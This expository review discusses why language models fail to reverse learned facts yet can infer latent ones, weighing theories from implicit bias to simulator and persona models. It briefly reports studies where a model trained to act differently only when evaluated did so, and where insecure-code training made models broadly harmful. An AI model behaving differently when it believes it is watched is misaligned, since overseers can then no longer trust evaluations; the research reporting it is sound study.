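The larger dataset also produced an exception to the curse. It described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with made-up words in place of the real ones. After fine-tuning on these, Gemini reversed facts better than chance, although it did better still with the articles in its prompt. The team attributes this to other facts that also suggest the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" isn't trained to say that eagles are birds, but it may also learn that eagles have wings, which suggests that they are. The later study of latent learning found that small models reversed facts fairly well when the data contained strong associations like this, and less well when the researchers weakened them.

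*Latent learning* suggests that associations may also explain why some models answered in German after training on descriptions of the Pangolin chatbot. That is plausible because those documents mentioned both Pangolin and German, but it is less plausible for City 50337, whose training text contained only distances. Byrnes's explanation fits that case better, and the fine-tuning study came close to the same idea. To test whether models could learn an unfamiliar procedure, its team invented a form of differentiation in which sin becomes "meep" and bˣ becomes xᵇ. They avoided a familiar procedure because a model could simply learn to connect the new symbols to what it already knew.

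Gemini applied these rules to new combinations about as well as to combinations from its training. But the team scored only the transformed expressions. Asking Gemini to state the rules would have been a good test of Byrnes's explanation, because the model had no existing concept of the whole procedure to connect the rules to.

### Why models don't store facts both ways

This view explains the reversal curse less easily than it first appears. Pretraining text states many facts in both orders, often in separate documents. A model that stored each new fact in both directions would therefore be better at predicting the second document when it came, which would lower the loss over the whole of pretraining.

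Berglund and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their point about myopic updates doesn't rule out a model that has learned to store A and B symmetrically. They also argue that a good "meta-learner", a system that learns how to learn, would make "B is A" more probable after training on "A is B", because people often vary the order. Language models evidently aren't good meta-learners in this sense, but the loss-usefulness account doesn't explain why.

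Several experiments have given models plenty of opportunity to form the habit of reversing facts. A third of the facts appeared in both orders in the original celebrity experiment, 70% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with transformers, and 99% in *Latent learning*. In all three, the models could not reverse the facts that appeared in only one order.

A little algebra suggests a reason. An update with step size η on the forward fact changes the loss on the reversed fact by approximately

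−η × (gradient of the forward loss) · (gradient of the reverse loss)

A gradient is the list of slopes for each weight, and the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the results. In the four-token model, this product is zero because the two losses depend on different rows. Storing facts symmetrically means arranging the weights so that the product is large and positive. Training lowers both losses, but increasing the product doesn't directly lower either one. A larger product would help only later, when the reversed fact appeared in another document. Reversing a fact in the prompt, however, directly lowers the loss on the same document.

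Some models have nevertheless formed the habit. Wang and Sun's small transformers did so once each entity had the same representation for reading and writing. Ma and colleagues got a similar effect in a language model by adding identity sentences to its training text. The theorem by Zhu and colleagues doesn't contradict these results, because it assumes so many dimensions that the vectors for different tokens are nearly at right angles. Under that assumption, one fact can have little effect on another.

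In both cases, the models learned to give reversed answers that would not have lowered the loss on any of their training text, so someone who asked only what lowers the loss would have missed this ability. The account allows for accidental abilities, but these researchers produced this one on purpose by changing how models represent names.

### Deciding in advance what is useful

Whether the account passes the two-sided test depends on what "useful" means:

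| An ability is useful if it | Reverses a new fact? | Names the hidden city? |
|---|---|---|
| lowers the loss in fine-tuning | No | No |
| would lower the loss in pretraining, as a general habit | Yes | Yes |
| lowers the loss in fine-tuning, or comes with an existing idea that does | No | Yes |

Only the last definition gives the right answer to both questions, and it is easy to choose once the results are known. Byrnes's comment, like the other explanations here, came after the result it explains. Before the experiments, a proponent of the account could have used any of the three definitions, and two of them would have led to a forecast of either success in both cases or failure in both.

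A forecaster could, however, fix the third definition in advance. Before fine-tuning, they could check whether the model already connects the idea to the words that the test requires. For a hidden city, they might describe its location in another way and ask the model for its name. They would then consider whether predicting the training text would connect the code name to that idea. Mehri and Schütze's measurements of what models represented before fine-tuning show that such checks can be informative. A forecast made this way could also turn out wrong, as it probably would have for x + 5.

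A harder problem is that two solutions can lower the loss equally well. In another experiment in *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues put relevant earlier documents in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The models did very well on the missing reversals, but only if some of the training sequences also contained a fact together with its reversal. Without those sequences, accuracy was only about 12%, and about 6% on the equivalent codebook test. Models trained without them could have lowered their loss by learning to use the supplied documents or by memorizing the facts, and they probably relied mostly on memory. In the hidden-cities experiment, models could similarly have lowered their loss by finding one location or by memorizing thousands of distances, and they found the location at least some of the time. The view that training builds only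 what lowers the loss doesn't explain why the two cases came out differently.

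## The view that a preference for simple weights explains both results

Two sets of weights that predict the training text equally well have the same loss. Gradient descent, a long run of gradient updates, still tends towards particular sets of weights. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because nobody writes it into the loss.

A small example has two weights, x and y, and a loss of (x + y − 2)². Any pair that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, including (2, 0) and (−50, 52). But if both weights start at 0, the slope is always the same for both, so every update changes them equally and they stop at (1, 1). Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares.

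In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) studied models whose weight matrix is the product of two other matrices. They conjectured that gradient descent from very small initial values finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a different measure of size. In 2025 and 2026, two overlapping teams used this idea to explain why models draw some unstated conclusions but can't reverse facts.

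### What the nuclear norm measures

A matrix with two rows and two columns turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse. Its two singular values are half the ellipse's length and half its width, and the nuclear norm is their sum. For a matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

nuclear norm = √(a² + b² + c² + d² + 2|ad − bc|)

Without the last term, this is the Frobenius norm, the usual measure of a matrix's size. The last term is zero when one row is a multiple of the other, so keeping the nuclear norm small favours rows that share a pattern.

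Suppose the training text says that Nina lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. To keep things simple, let training set the three weights for these facts to exactly 1. The text doesn't mention Raul's language, so the fourth weight, g, is free:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Nina | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | g |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + g²), which is smallest at g = 0, where nothing connects Raul to French. The nuclear norm is √(3 + g² + 2|g − 1|). It is about 2.24 at g = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 at g = 1, where Raul's row is the same as Nina's. A model that minimizes the nuclear norm will therefore answer that Raul speaks French.

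Multiplying two matrices has this effect because the model no longer has a separate number for each pair. The weight between Raul and French is now the product of a vector for Raul and a vector for French. Training on "Raul lives in Paris" pulls Raul's vector towards the Paris vector. Nina's two facts pull the Paris and French vectors towards hers, and so towards each other. Raul's vector therefore ends up close to the French vector, although no training sentence contains both words.

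### One model that draws the implication and one that can't

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested this on a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The head's value matrix picks out the information to copy, and its output matrix turns that information into scores for the next token. Theorists often merge the two matrices into one, which is easier to analyse and can represent exactly the same functions. Huang and colleagues trained both versions.

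The experiment used 80 invented people in 20 groups of four. Everyone in a group shared a fact, such as a city, and an implication, such as a language. The training data gave every person's fact, but the implication for only one person per group. The test was to predict the implication for each of the other three. Both versions predicted the training data perfectly. The version with separate matrices also reached zero test loss, while the merged version failed to generalize at all.

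Their main theorem explains the difference. As training continues, the weights keep growing, so only their proportions settle down. In the merged version, they approach the proportions of the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm that scores every right answer in training at least 1 higher than every wrong one. With separate matrices, the nuclear norm takes the place of the Frobenius norm. Huang and colleagues then worked out the margin, the right implication's lead over the wrong ones, for people whose implication the training data left out. In the merged version, the margin over the other possible implications is exactly 0. With separate matrices,

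margin ≥ √(people per group with a stated implication / people per group without one)

with a cap of 1 on the right-hand side. For one person with and three without, this gives about 0.58. The margin is positive even if the data state the implication for just one person, so the theory predicts that a model will pick up such links from very few examples.

For separate matrices, the proof shows only that training approaches a point that meets the standard conditions for a minimum, which needn't be the minimum itself. In the experiment, however, the trained weights had the pattern the theory predicts.

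### The same link when it is false

This calculation does not depend on whether living in Paris has anything to do with speaking French, so the same mechanism should produce false conclusions as readily as true ones.

To check this, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on statements about 100 invented people. They divided the people among five fact-and-implication pairs, with 20 people to each pair. The models saw both the fact and the implication for four of the 20, and only the fact for the other 16. One set of pairs matched cities with their real languages. Another matched them with wrong ones, such as Paris with Mandarin. The other three sets linked unrelated things, so that people born in Brazil, for example, might all program in Assembly. The scores give the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top:

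| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

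The ten candidates were the five facts and the five implications. A model that guessed at random among the languages would therefore average 2. Of the 20 scores for made-up links, 17 beat that, some only narrowly. The researchers also tried six learning rates for each model and set of pairs and reported the best test score, which makes the results look stronger.

The near-perfect first column is the weakest evidence for the theory because these models had already learned that Parisians speak French, so two chained lookups would have been enough to produce it. The link between Brazil and Assembly, by contrast, could only have come from the fine-tuning data.

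Huang and colleagues call the false conclusions hallucinations, which may be too harsh. If a dataset gives the programming language of some Brazilians, and all of them use Assembly, it's reasonable to guess that the next Brazilian does too. But a model may then output that guess as if it were a fact.

### Why reversal stays at zero

Ma and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier paper, applied the same theorem to the reversal curse. Zhu and colleagues had used a merged matrix to prove the asymmetry in one-layer models. Models with merged matrices can't draw simple implications either, so the merging might have caused the failure to reverse.

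It wasn't. In their model, each column of the matrix stands for a name the model reads and each row for a name it can write. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets one weight, again simplified here to 1:

| | Read "Alice" | Read "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Write "Alice" | 0 | g |
| Write "Bob" | 1 | 0 |

The nuclear norm is now 1 + |g|, which is smallest at g = 0. The reversed fact shares no pattern with the forward one, so storing it only adds to the norm. Theorem 3.3 in the paper extends this to any number of couples. The block of weights that leads from husbands back to wives gives every wife the same score, so right and wrong answers tie exactly.

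The identity statements, which link each name to itself, fill in the two remaining weights:

| | Read "Alice" | Read "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Write "Alice" | 1 | g |
| Write "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

These are the same numbers as for Nina and Raul, so the nuclear norm is smallest at g = 1 and the model can name Bob's wife. The same holds for any number of couples, by the paper's next theorem.

In this model, the two problems match because they are the same problem. Training gives two facts about "Alice's husband", that his name is Bob and that his wife is Alice, but only one about "Bob", that his name is Bob. The model transfers the fact about the wife from "Alice's husband" to "Bob", just as it transferred a language to Raul from someone else in Paris. Ma and colleagues proved this equivalence for a suitable choice of the vector that represents "the name of".

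### Trying the remedy on a language model

The theory predicts that the remedy will raise accuracy on reversed questions from chance to 100%. It did so in a one-layer transformer trained on ten pairs. In the language model Llama 3.2, accuracy reached only about 50%, both for 100 randomly matched couples and for 100 parent-child pairs. Ma and colleagues give the figure as 40% in the abstract on the ICLR website.

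The details fit the theory less well. When the added sentences had the plain form "The name of Alice is Alice", Llama never learned to reverse anything. By the end of training, it answered that Bob's wife was Bob about 60% of the time. The version that worked replaced this sentence with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. The theory was useful here, since the new wording came from the equivalence proof. But it also treats the two wordings as the same problem, so it doesn't explain why only one worked.

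The new wording also makes the success a little less impressive, because it gives the model practice at writing "Alice" in reply to a question about somebody's wife. But the sentence is true whoever Alice's husband is, so it doesn't reveal the answer. The model still has to connect "Alice's husband" with Bob.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long. In the proof, every name is a single token. Accuracy also varied with weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each update. It was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Some effect is expected because weight decay also favours a small nuclear norm, but this dependence suggests that the bias of gradient descent alone may be too weak in a real model.

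### From one layer to many

Mathematicians had found problems with the nuclear norm well before anyone applied it to these experiments. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that training drives every norm towards infinity in some matrix problems. They suggested that training instead favours low rank, meaning few nonzero singular values. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, constructed counterexamples to the 2017 conjecture and also argued that training favours low rank.

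This only weakens the explanation a little. The 2017 conjecture was about squared errors, whereas Huang and colleagues' theorem is about the loss that language models use. Minimizing rank also gives the same answers in the small examples. With the forward fact alone, the matrix has rank 1 only if g = 0, and with the identity statements it has rank 1 only if g = 1.

Experiments on deeper networks are a more serious challenge. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorize the links between points in a large network made up of many separate paths leading out from one central point. Given the far end of a path, the model had to name the first point on it. Training included the answers for three-quarters of the paths, but only the individual links for the rest. On those paths, in networks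 of as many as 50,000 points, models reached up to 100% accuracy. Points on the same path were close together in the models' internal representations, even when the models trained on the links alone.

This is much closer to the hidden cities than anything in the one-layer papers, since the model assembles a kind of map from scattered local facts. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't easily explain the map. For networks like this one, a plain table of links takes up about as much space as the map, and its norm is at most twice as large. The models could learn such a table, and on very small networks they found it after two updates, while the map took about a hundred. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the bias described by Huang and colleagues may help when training includes some examples of the reasoning, but not that it explains why a map forms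 without any. They also had to train on the links in both directions in their large networks to avoid the reversal curse, so a model can form a map and still not learn to reverse links on its own.

Another difficulty comes from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025), which first used the identity statements, to help models combine two facts. It explains their success with the same nuclear-norm theorem. Accuracy was almost perfect when each person had one relation but fell steadily as the number rose to nine. The paper also argues that large models already learn the identity link in pretraining, because they can copy and restate names. If so, the theory seems to predict that pretrained models will reverse new facts without added identity statements, but they don't. A defender could reply that copying a name from the prompt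 is a different skill from connecting the name's two representations in the weights.

The order of training also matters. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studied a related one-block model in which attention also learns. It proved that the model transfers a property between two things if it learns what they have in common first, or learns everything together. If the model learns the property first, it can fit all the training data and still fail to transfer it. Experiments on models with up to 8 billion weights broadly agreed with the proof. A rule that picks the smallest weights that fit all the facts would give the same answer in either order.

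### Whether the remedy counts as a forecast

This view comes closer to passing the two-sided test than the previous ones, because a single calculation gives both a failure and a success without anyone having to define "useful". But the success is not one of the original ones, since neither paper analyses hidden cities or self-descriptions. A preference for shared structure might explain why a model would learn one location for City 50337 rather than memorize thousands of distances, but nobody has proved this, and the results on paths and links suggest that the reason may be different.

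The calculation also depends on which simplified model is used. With a merged matrix, it predicts failure on both reversal and implications, but with separate matrices it predicts both results correctly. If each name has a single vector for both reading and writing, as in the simplest model that Noroozizadeh and colleagues study, "A then B" always gets the same score as "B then A", so reversal works automatically. The main idea was available in 2017, but a forecaster in 2022 would have had to choose among these models without knowing which resembled GPT-3 in the relevant respect.

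The explanation of the reversal curse is therefore a retrodiction, though a fairly good one. Huang and colleagues developed their theorem to explain implications, not reversal, so the curse is almost use-novel evidence for it. It isn't fully use-novel because the team knew about the curse and chose to represent "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband" when they applied the theorem.

The remedy deserves more credit, because nobody knew whether identity statements would help a language model with reversal, and the experiment could easily have shown that they didn't. But the statements had already worked for combining two facts, and the paper doesn't point to a prediction recorded before the test. The first wording failed, and the main experiments used the weight decay that had given the highest accuracy on the reversed questions. The theory got the direction of the effect right but was off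 by about half on its size. The result does support the theory, but it falls short of a forecast, and it doesn't make the explanation of the 2023 result a forecast either. A forecast would require someone to choose the wording and settings and write down the expected accuracy before training a model on a relation that nobody has tried.

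## The view that models learn a picture of the world or of a character

The explanations so far all start from the network or its training. Many people instead predict what a model will do by asking what it knows or whom it is imitating.

This view has two versions, and many people hold both. In the first, training compresses text into an abstract picture of the world, usually called a world model, which the language model uses when it answers. In the second, a language model predicts text by imitating whoever would have written it, so a chatbot is a character that the model plays.

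### One record of each fact

The argument for a world model is that people word the same fact in a huge number of ways, so a network with limited capacity does better to store each fact once and generate the wording as needed. If it stores "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" as a link between two people, it should be able to name either one when asked about the other.

The reversal curse surprised people who thought this way. In the LessWrong discussion of Berglund, Tong and colleagues' post *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, one reader "would have confidently predicted the opposite result" for the largest models, having expected an abstract association that the model could turn back into language in many ways. The reader concluded that models were either a bit more like "stochastic parrots", which string words together by statistics alone, or had world models much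 stranger than expected. The reader wrote this after seeing the result, so it isn't a forecast, but it is probably honest because people seldom claim wrong predictions they didn't make.

A short calculation gives an idea of how badly the view missed. Suppose a model treats 1,000 people as equally likely to have directed *A Journey Through Time*. After training, it gives that description a probability of 0.5 after Daphne Barrington's name and one in a million after any other name. Bayes' rule, which turns conditional probabilities round, then gives

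p(Barrington | description) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.998

The largest GPT-3's figure was about 1 in 35,000.

Bayes' rule applies here to facts, but a language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, so GPT-3 wasn't breaking the laws of probability. "Barrington directed the film" and "the film's director is Barrington" are different strings, and a model can assign any probability to one without contradicting the probability it assigns to the other. The world model was supposed to connect the two sentences.

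A defender of world models could say that storing facts compactly doesn't make them easy to retrieve. A phone book sorted by number contains nothing that one sorted by name doesn't, so storing both would waste space. But with only the one sorted by name, a model might have to search every entry to find a number's owner, and a model that answers without writing anything down has only as many steps as it has layers. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the view's prediction, because the view now needs a separate theory of which facts a model can retrieve from which cues, and the lookup view is already such a theory.

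A commenter called Leo suggested that networks may be "denormalized", a term from databases. A normalized database stores a family's address once and points every family member's record to it, while a denormalized one copies the address into each record. A network might similarly hold a fact several times, once for each context that needs it. One of the paper's authors agreed that we should be uncertain about models' internal pictures of the world, and shouldn't assume those pictures are human-like just because models behave in human-like ways on many prompts.

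Another commenter thought a model shouldn't merge the two orders, since "A mothered B" doesn't mean B mothered A. But as a reply pointed out, "A mothered B" does make it more likely that B knows A, likes A or is related to A, so a world model should at least have linked B to A.

The view fits the hidden-city results much better. A single location accounts for thousands of distances, so a model that builds compact pictures of the world should infer the location and then be able to answer questions about the food there. In 2026, a defender of simulator theory described this as ordinary Bayesian learning, since the simplest explanation of the distances is that City 50337 is another name for Paris. The defender added that almost any view of language models would have predicted the result. That seems too generous, because someone who thought models only do one-way lookups would have predicted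 failure. The Bayesian explanation also assumes that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning, which is a conjecture. A learner that applied Bayes' rule to facts would have found Paris, but it would also have named Barrington, which the models failed to do.

### A simulator and its characters

Simulator theory comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 LessWrong post by a writer using the name janus. It concerns base models, which have been through pretraining only. On this theory, a base model is not an agent with aims of its own. It imitates the processes that produce text, and most of those processes involve people. A network trained on weather records would learn to simulate cyclones in much the same way, without being one. The 2026 defender writes the theory as a conditional probability:

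P(behaviour | training text, prompt)

Training a chatbot adds another condition, that helpful assistants are common. This makes other characters less likely, but a suitable prompt can still bring them out.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) traces the persona selection model back to this framework. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim that the general idea is original. Their version includes a rule for predicting generalization, which is that training a model to answer x with y should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to x.

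The rule has the form of a Bayesian update:

p(character | answer) ∝ p(answer | character) × p(character)

Suppose a bold character takes a gamble 90% of the time and a cautious one 30%, and the odds that the Assistant is bold start at 1 to 9. Each risky choice in the training data triples the odds, so they are even after two choices and 27 to 1 after five. Real training adjusts weights and doesn't compute odds, but it should push in the same direction. If someone then asks the Assistant whether it likes risk, a bold character who tells the truth will say yes.

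This is a natural explanation of why models trained on risky choices can describe themselves as risk-takers. The training examples don't need to mention risk, because in human writing, people who act boldly often call themselves bold. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the assumption that the characters exist before this training. It found directions for character traits within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and these directions could still steer the model after its chatbot training.

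Marks and colleagues also apply their model to the Pangolin chatbot. A document stating that Pangolin answers in German is evidence about a character, just as examples of its answers would be, so a language model trained on the document should answer in German when it plays Pangolin. They cite a similar experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. After this training, the model added type hints when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

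The rule can also distinguish cases that look almost the same. Models trained to write insecure code often become harmful in general, but much less so if the training prompts ask for insecure code. The answers are the same in both cases, but they imply different things about the writer. Somebody who slips a flaw into your code is probably malicious, while somebody who supplies one on request is probably just helpful. The lookup view gives no obvious reason to expect the models to behave differently.

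The rule's weak point is the phrase "what sort of character". For the insecure code, the 2026 defender lists a spy, a disgruntled employee, an internet troll and a professor's assistant preparing examples for a security course. The troll would be nasty about everything, while the professor's assistant would be pleasant about everything except the code. The defender, who already knew the result, gave the troll a probability of perhaps 20% at most. So a forecaster has to weigh the characters before the rule gives a definite prediction, and someone explaining a known result can choose weights that fit it. It is also not obvious how to apply the rule to stories about other people, whose traits can pass to the Assistant too, as *Story Imprinting* (2026) found.

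Risk-taking is a simpler case, but even there the evidence is mixed. When Kocielnik, Song and colleagues steered models towards gambling, the models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed. If the models had taken on a bolder character, those descriptions should have changed too.

### Why the character should have known

In the 2023 discussion, a commenter argued that the reversal curse counts against the idea that models "are just simulating people". If that idea were right, the model would know that A is B and would simulate someone clever enough to answer an extremely easy question about it, especially since the training data contained other facts in both orders. But the model failed to answer. The commenter allowed that the idea might be a straw man, and preferred to say that training "updated" a model on a text, not that the model had "read" it.

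The same commenter admitted in a footnote to not knowing how to reconcile this with the finding that models sometimes act on what training documents say about them. One of the paper's authors, who had worked on both experiments, called the point about simulation a good one but didn't have a full explanation for both results either.

*You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating*, another LessWrong post, makes a similar objection based on facts that models invent. It shows a model reviewing films that don't exist, in the voices of characters known for telling the truth. A faithful imitation of such a character would say it hadn't heard of the film. The post argues that "predicting the next token" describes what the model does better than "simulating a character".

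How much either objection weakens the view depends on how literally one takes "simulate". In a later exchange, a critic said that if "inner beings" controlled most of a model's output, they would presumably be smart enough to remember the reversal. Others replied that *Simulators* never proposed inner beings and describes what models do, not the mechanism. That defence is fair, but if "the model simulates people" means only that its text resembles what people write, it implies nothing about whether a model that learned a new fact in one order can recall it in the other.

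### Can the view be saved?

Berglund and colleagues first posted their paper on 21 September 2023. The replies defending the view that models simulate characters came with the paper or after it, though some used much older ideas.

One reply is that the character is consistent but the model's memory works in only one direction. Marks and colleagues use this kind of argument for other odd mistakes, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. In either case, the author could still have been trying to write a believable character. By the same reasoning, a model that can't recall Barrington when given the film can't write a character who does.

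This could well be true, and it fits the evidence that names work as keys. But the explanation comes entirely from the theory of memory, and the theory of characters doesn't predict the direction in which a model can recall a fact. Before 2023, anyone could have said that a model can't simulate what it isn't able to do. They would still have had to guess that this included reversing a simple fact, which the model could do easily when the fact was in its prompt. The 2026 defender concedes that some early speculation about simulators ignored limits on ability.

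Another reply is that people have the same trouble. One commenter finds it easier to go from a foreign word to its meaning than the reverse, and said that a simulation of the commenter would show the reversal curse many times over. One of the paper's authors guessed that people do learn in one direction and get around this by rehearsing pairs both ways, as in "casa, house, casa, house", but called the idea "highly speculative". Psychologists had studied backward recall long before the paper, so this reply could have been made in advance.

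If models inherit the limits of human memory, though, they should also have failed to find the hidden cities. A person who had read thousands of distances in random order, with no map and nothing to write on, would be very unlikely to work out that the hidden city was Paris.

A model that imitates people may learn that nobody states the fact in the reverse order. This worry, already raised about the experiments, is the reply that most plausibly follows from simulator theory itself. The arithmetic partly supports it. If people used each order half the time, the probability of 30 name-first sentences in a row would be 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion.

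But the test prompt already puts the description first, so the rarity of such sentences doesn't affect which name should come next. Someone who begins "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is" will presumably go on to name the director. For Barrington's name to be no likelier than a stranger's, the model would have to predict that people start this sentence only when they don't know the director's name or mean to avoid it. The multiple-choice results also make it unlikely that the name is being deliberately withheld.

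This reply also fits poorly with the inference experiments. No training statement about City 50337 mentioned Paris, and no example of the function kwoats gave its definition. A model that withheld whatever its training data left unstated should not have named the city or defined the function. The prompts did say that the code names stood for real cities, which might explain why the model named Paris, but there was no similar introduction to what the functions computed.

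Without these replies, both views predict success everywhere, as did the imaginary optimist, who scored worse than the coin-flipper. With them, the views can accommodate the reversal curse, but the versions based on human memory and on silence must then explain why out-of-context inference worked.

The character view has a better claim to have predicted the self-descriptions, because its main idea was published in 2022, three years before Betley, Bao and colleagues reported them. Marks and colleagues didn't write down their rule until 2026, and Marks had worked on *Connecting the Dots*, so the rule can't count as a prediction of these results. The 2026 defender asked two researchers from the teams behind these experiments whether simulator theory had guided them. Both had read *Simulators*, like nearly everyone in the field, but they hadn't used it to choose their experiments, and several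 of the results surprised them.

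## Signs of one-way knowledge before the curse was named

Nobody seems to have used simulator theory to forecast the reversal curse, although the theory had been public for a year. Relevant evidence may also have gone unused. Before Berglund and colleagues posted their paper on 21 September 2023, psychologists had compared forward and backward recall, and AI researchers had edited single facts inside language models and estimated how much a model learns from a reversed sentence. Some of this work came very close to the reversal curse, but much less of it gave any reason to expect that models would infer latent facts.

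### People, monkeys and early neural networks

In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, a child learns in his sleep that the Nile is the longest river in Africa but can't say which river is the longest in Africa. A reader of the blog Language Log remembered the scene when the reversal curse paper came out.

Huxley's child is fictional, but people do have difficulty with backward recall. Berglund and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Shu Chen Li and Stephan Lewandowsky, in which changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall. Li and Lewandowsky argued that the two directions depend on different mechanisms. This resembles the idea of separate lookup entries, but human recall would have been a poor basis for a forecast, because it suggests that models would do worse on reversed questions, not fail completely.

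Results from other animals come closer. Berglund and colleagues cite research in which primates that learned an association in one order in time often failed to carry it over to the opposite order. In March 2023, Timo van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggested that reversible use of symbols may be unique to the human brain. If so, a good learner doesn't automatically learn the reverse, and people who found the curse bizarre were generalizing from an unusual species. But this doesn't tell us whether to expect language models to learn like humans or like other animals, because they don't have brains and they learn from text written by humans.

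The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus claims he anticipated the failure in work from 1998 and 2001. His best-known argument from those years is that standard neural networks can't freely apply a rule to items unlike their training examples. For instance, a network that has learned to copy even binary numbers may fail to copy odd ones, because it has never had to write a 1 in the last place. This is close to the loss-usefulness account, and it correctly predicts the failure with Daphne Barrington, since the model never had to write her name after a description. But the argument is about rules in general and doesn't by itself single out reversal. Anyone who relied on it would probably have expected models to fail with the hidden cities and functions too. It is therefore closer to the imaginary pessimist's position than to a forecast of both results.

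### Neurons that read one thing and write another

In the lookup view, each neuron has a key that detects patterns in earlier text and a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested that description in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons and, for each one, found the 25 sentence openings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these openings and found at least one for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. One neuron responded to sentence openings about the military that ended in "base" or "bases", and another responded to text about television shows.

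To test the values, Geva and colleagues turned each one into a ranking of possible next tokens. They compared the top token with the token that followed the neuron's strongest example. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. In higher layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" concluded that many neurons store how to predict the next word directly from the pattern before it. Information stored this way is one-way by definition. But the paper didn't test reversed facts, and most of the patterns it describes are much less specific than "Tom Cruise's mother".

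Their results also suggest that a layer combines many entries rather than looking up a single one. A typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction was a token that none of its neurons ranked first. Since hundreds of entries contributed to each prediction, someone could reasonably have hoped that a combination of them would recover a reversed fact that no single entry held. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value description as one interpretation of what these layers do.

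Two other projects from the same period were less relevant to reversal than they sound. In 2020, Nora Kassner and colleagues studied whether BERT could learn rules such as symmetry, where "A is married to B" implies "B is married to A". But BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of them, so its success or failure wouldn't have settled whether an autoregressive model could learn such rules. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues measured whether models answer paraphrased prompts consistently. An inconsistent model evidently doesn't keep a single consistent record of each fact, but paraphrasing a question doesn't reverse it. GPT-3 later handled new wordings of the celebrity facts but still couldn't reverse them.

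### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. They then reran each prompt with random noise added to the subject's name, so that the model would probably no longer give the right answer (in this example, "Seattle"). Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring one piece of the original activity at a time.

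Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity only in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. So the model seems to retrieve much of its stored information about the Space Needle while processing the name, before it reaches the words that show what is being asked.

If that is right, it should be possible to change the fact by changing what the name retrieves. The team's editing method, called ROME, treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a store of keys and values. It finds the key k* that the layer produces on reading "Space Needle", and a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then alters W so that k* leads to v*. The full method takes account of which keys are common in ordinary text. Without that correction, the edit is

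new W = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*·k*)

and it changes the output for any other key k by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*·k) / (k*·k*)

When k equals k*, the fraction is 1 and the output becomes v*. When k is at right angles to k*, the fraction is 0 and the edit doesn't change the output.

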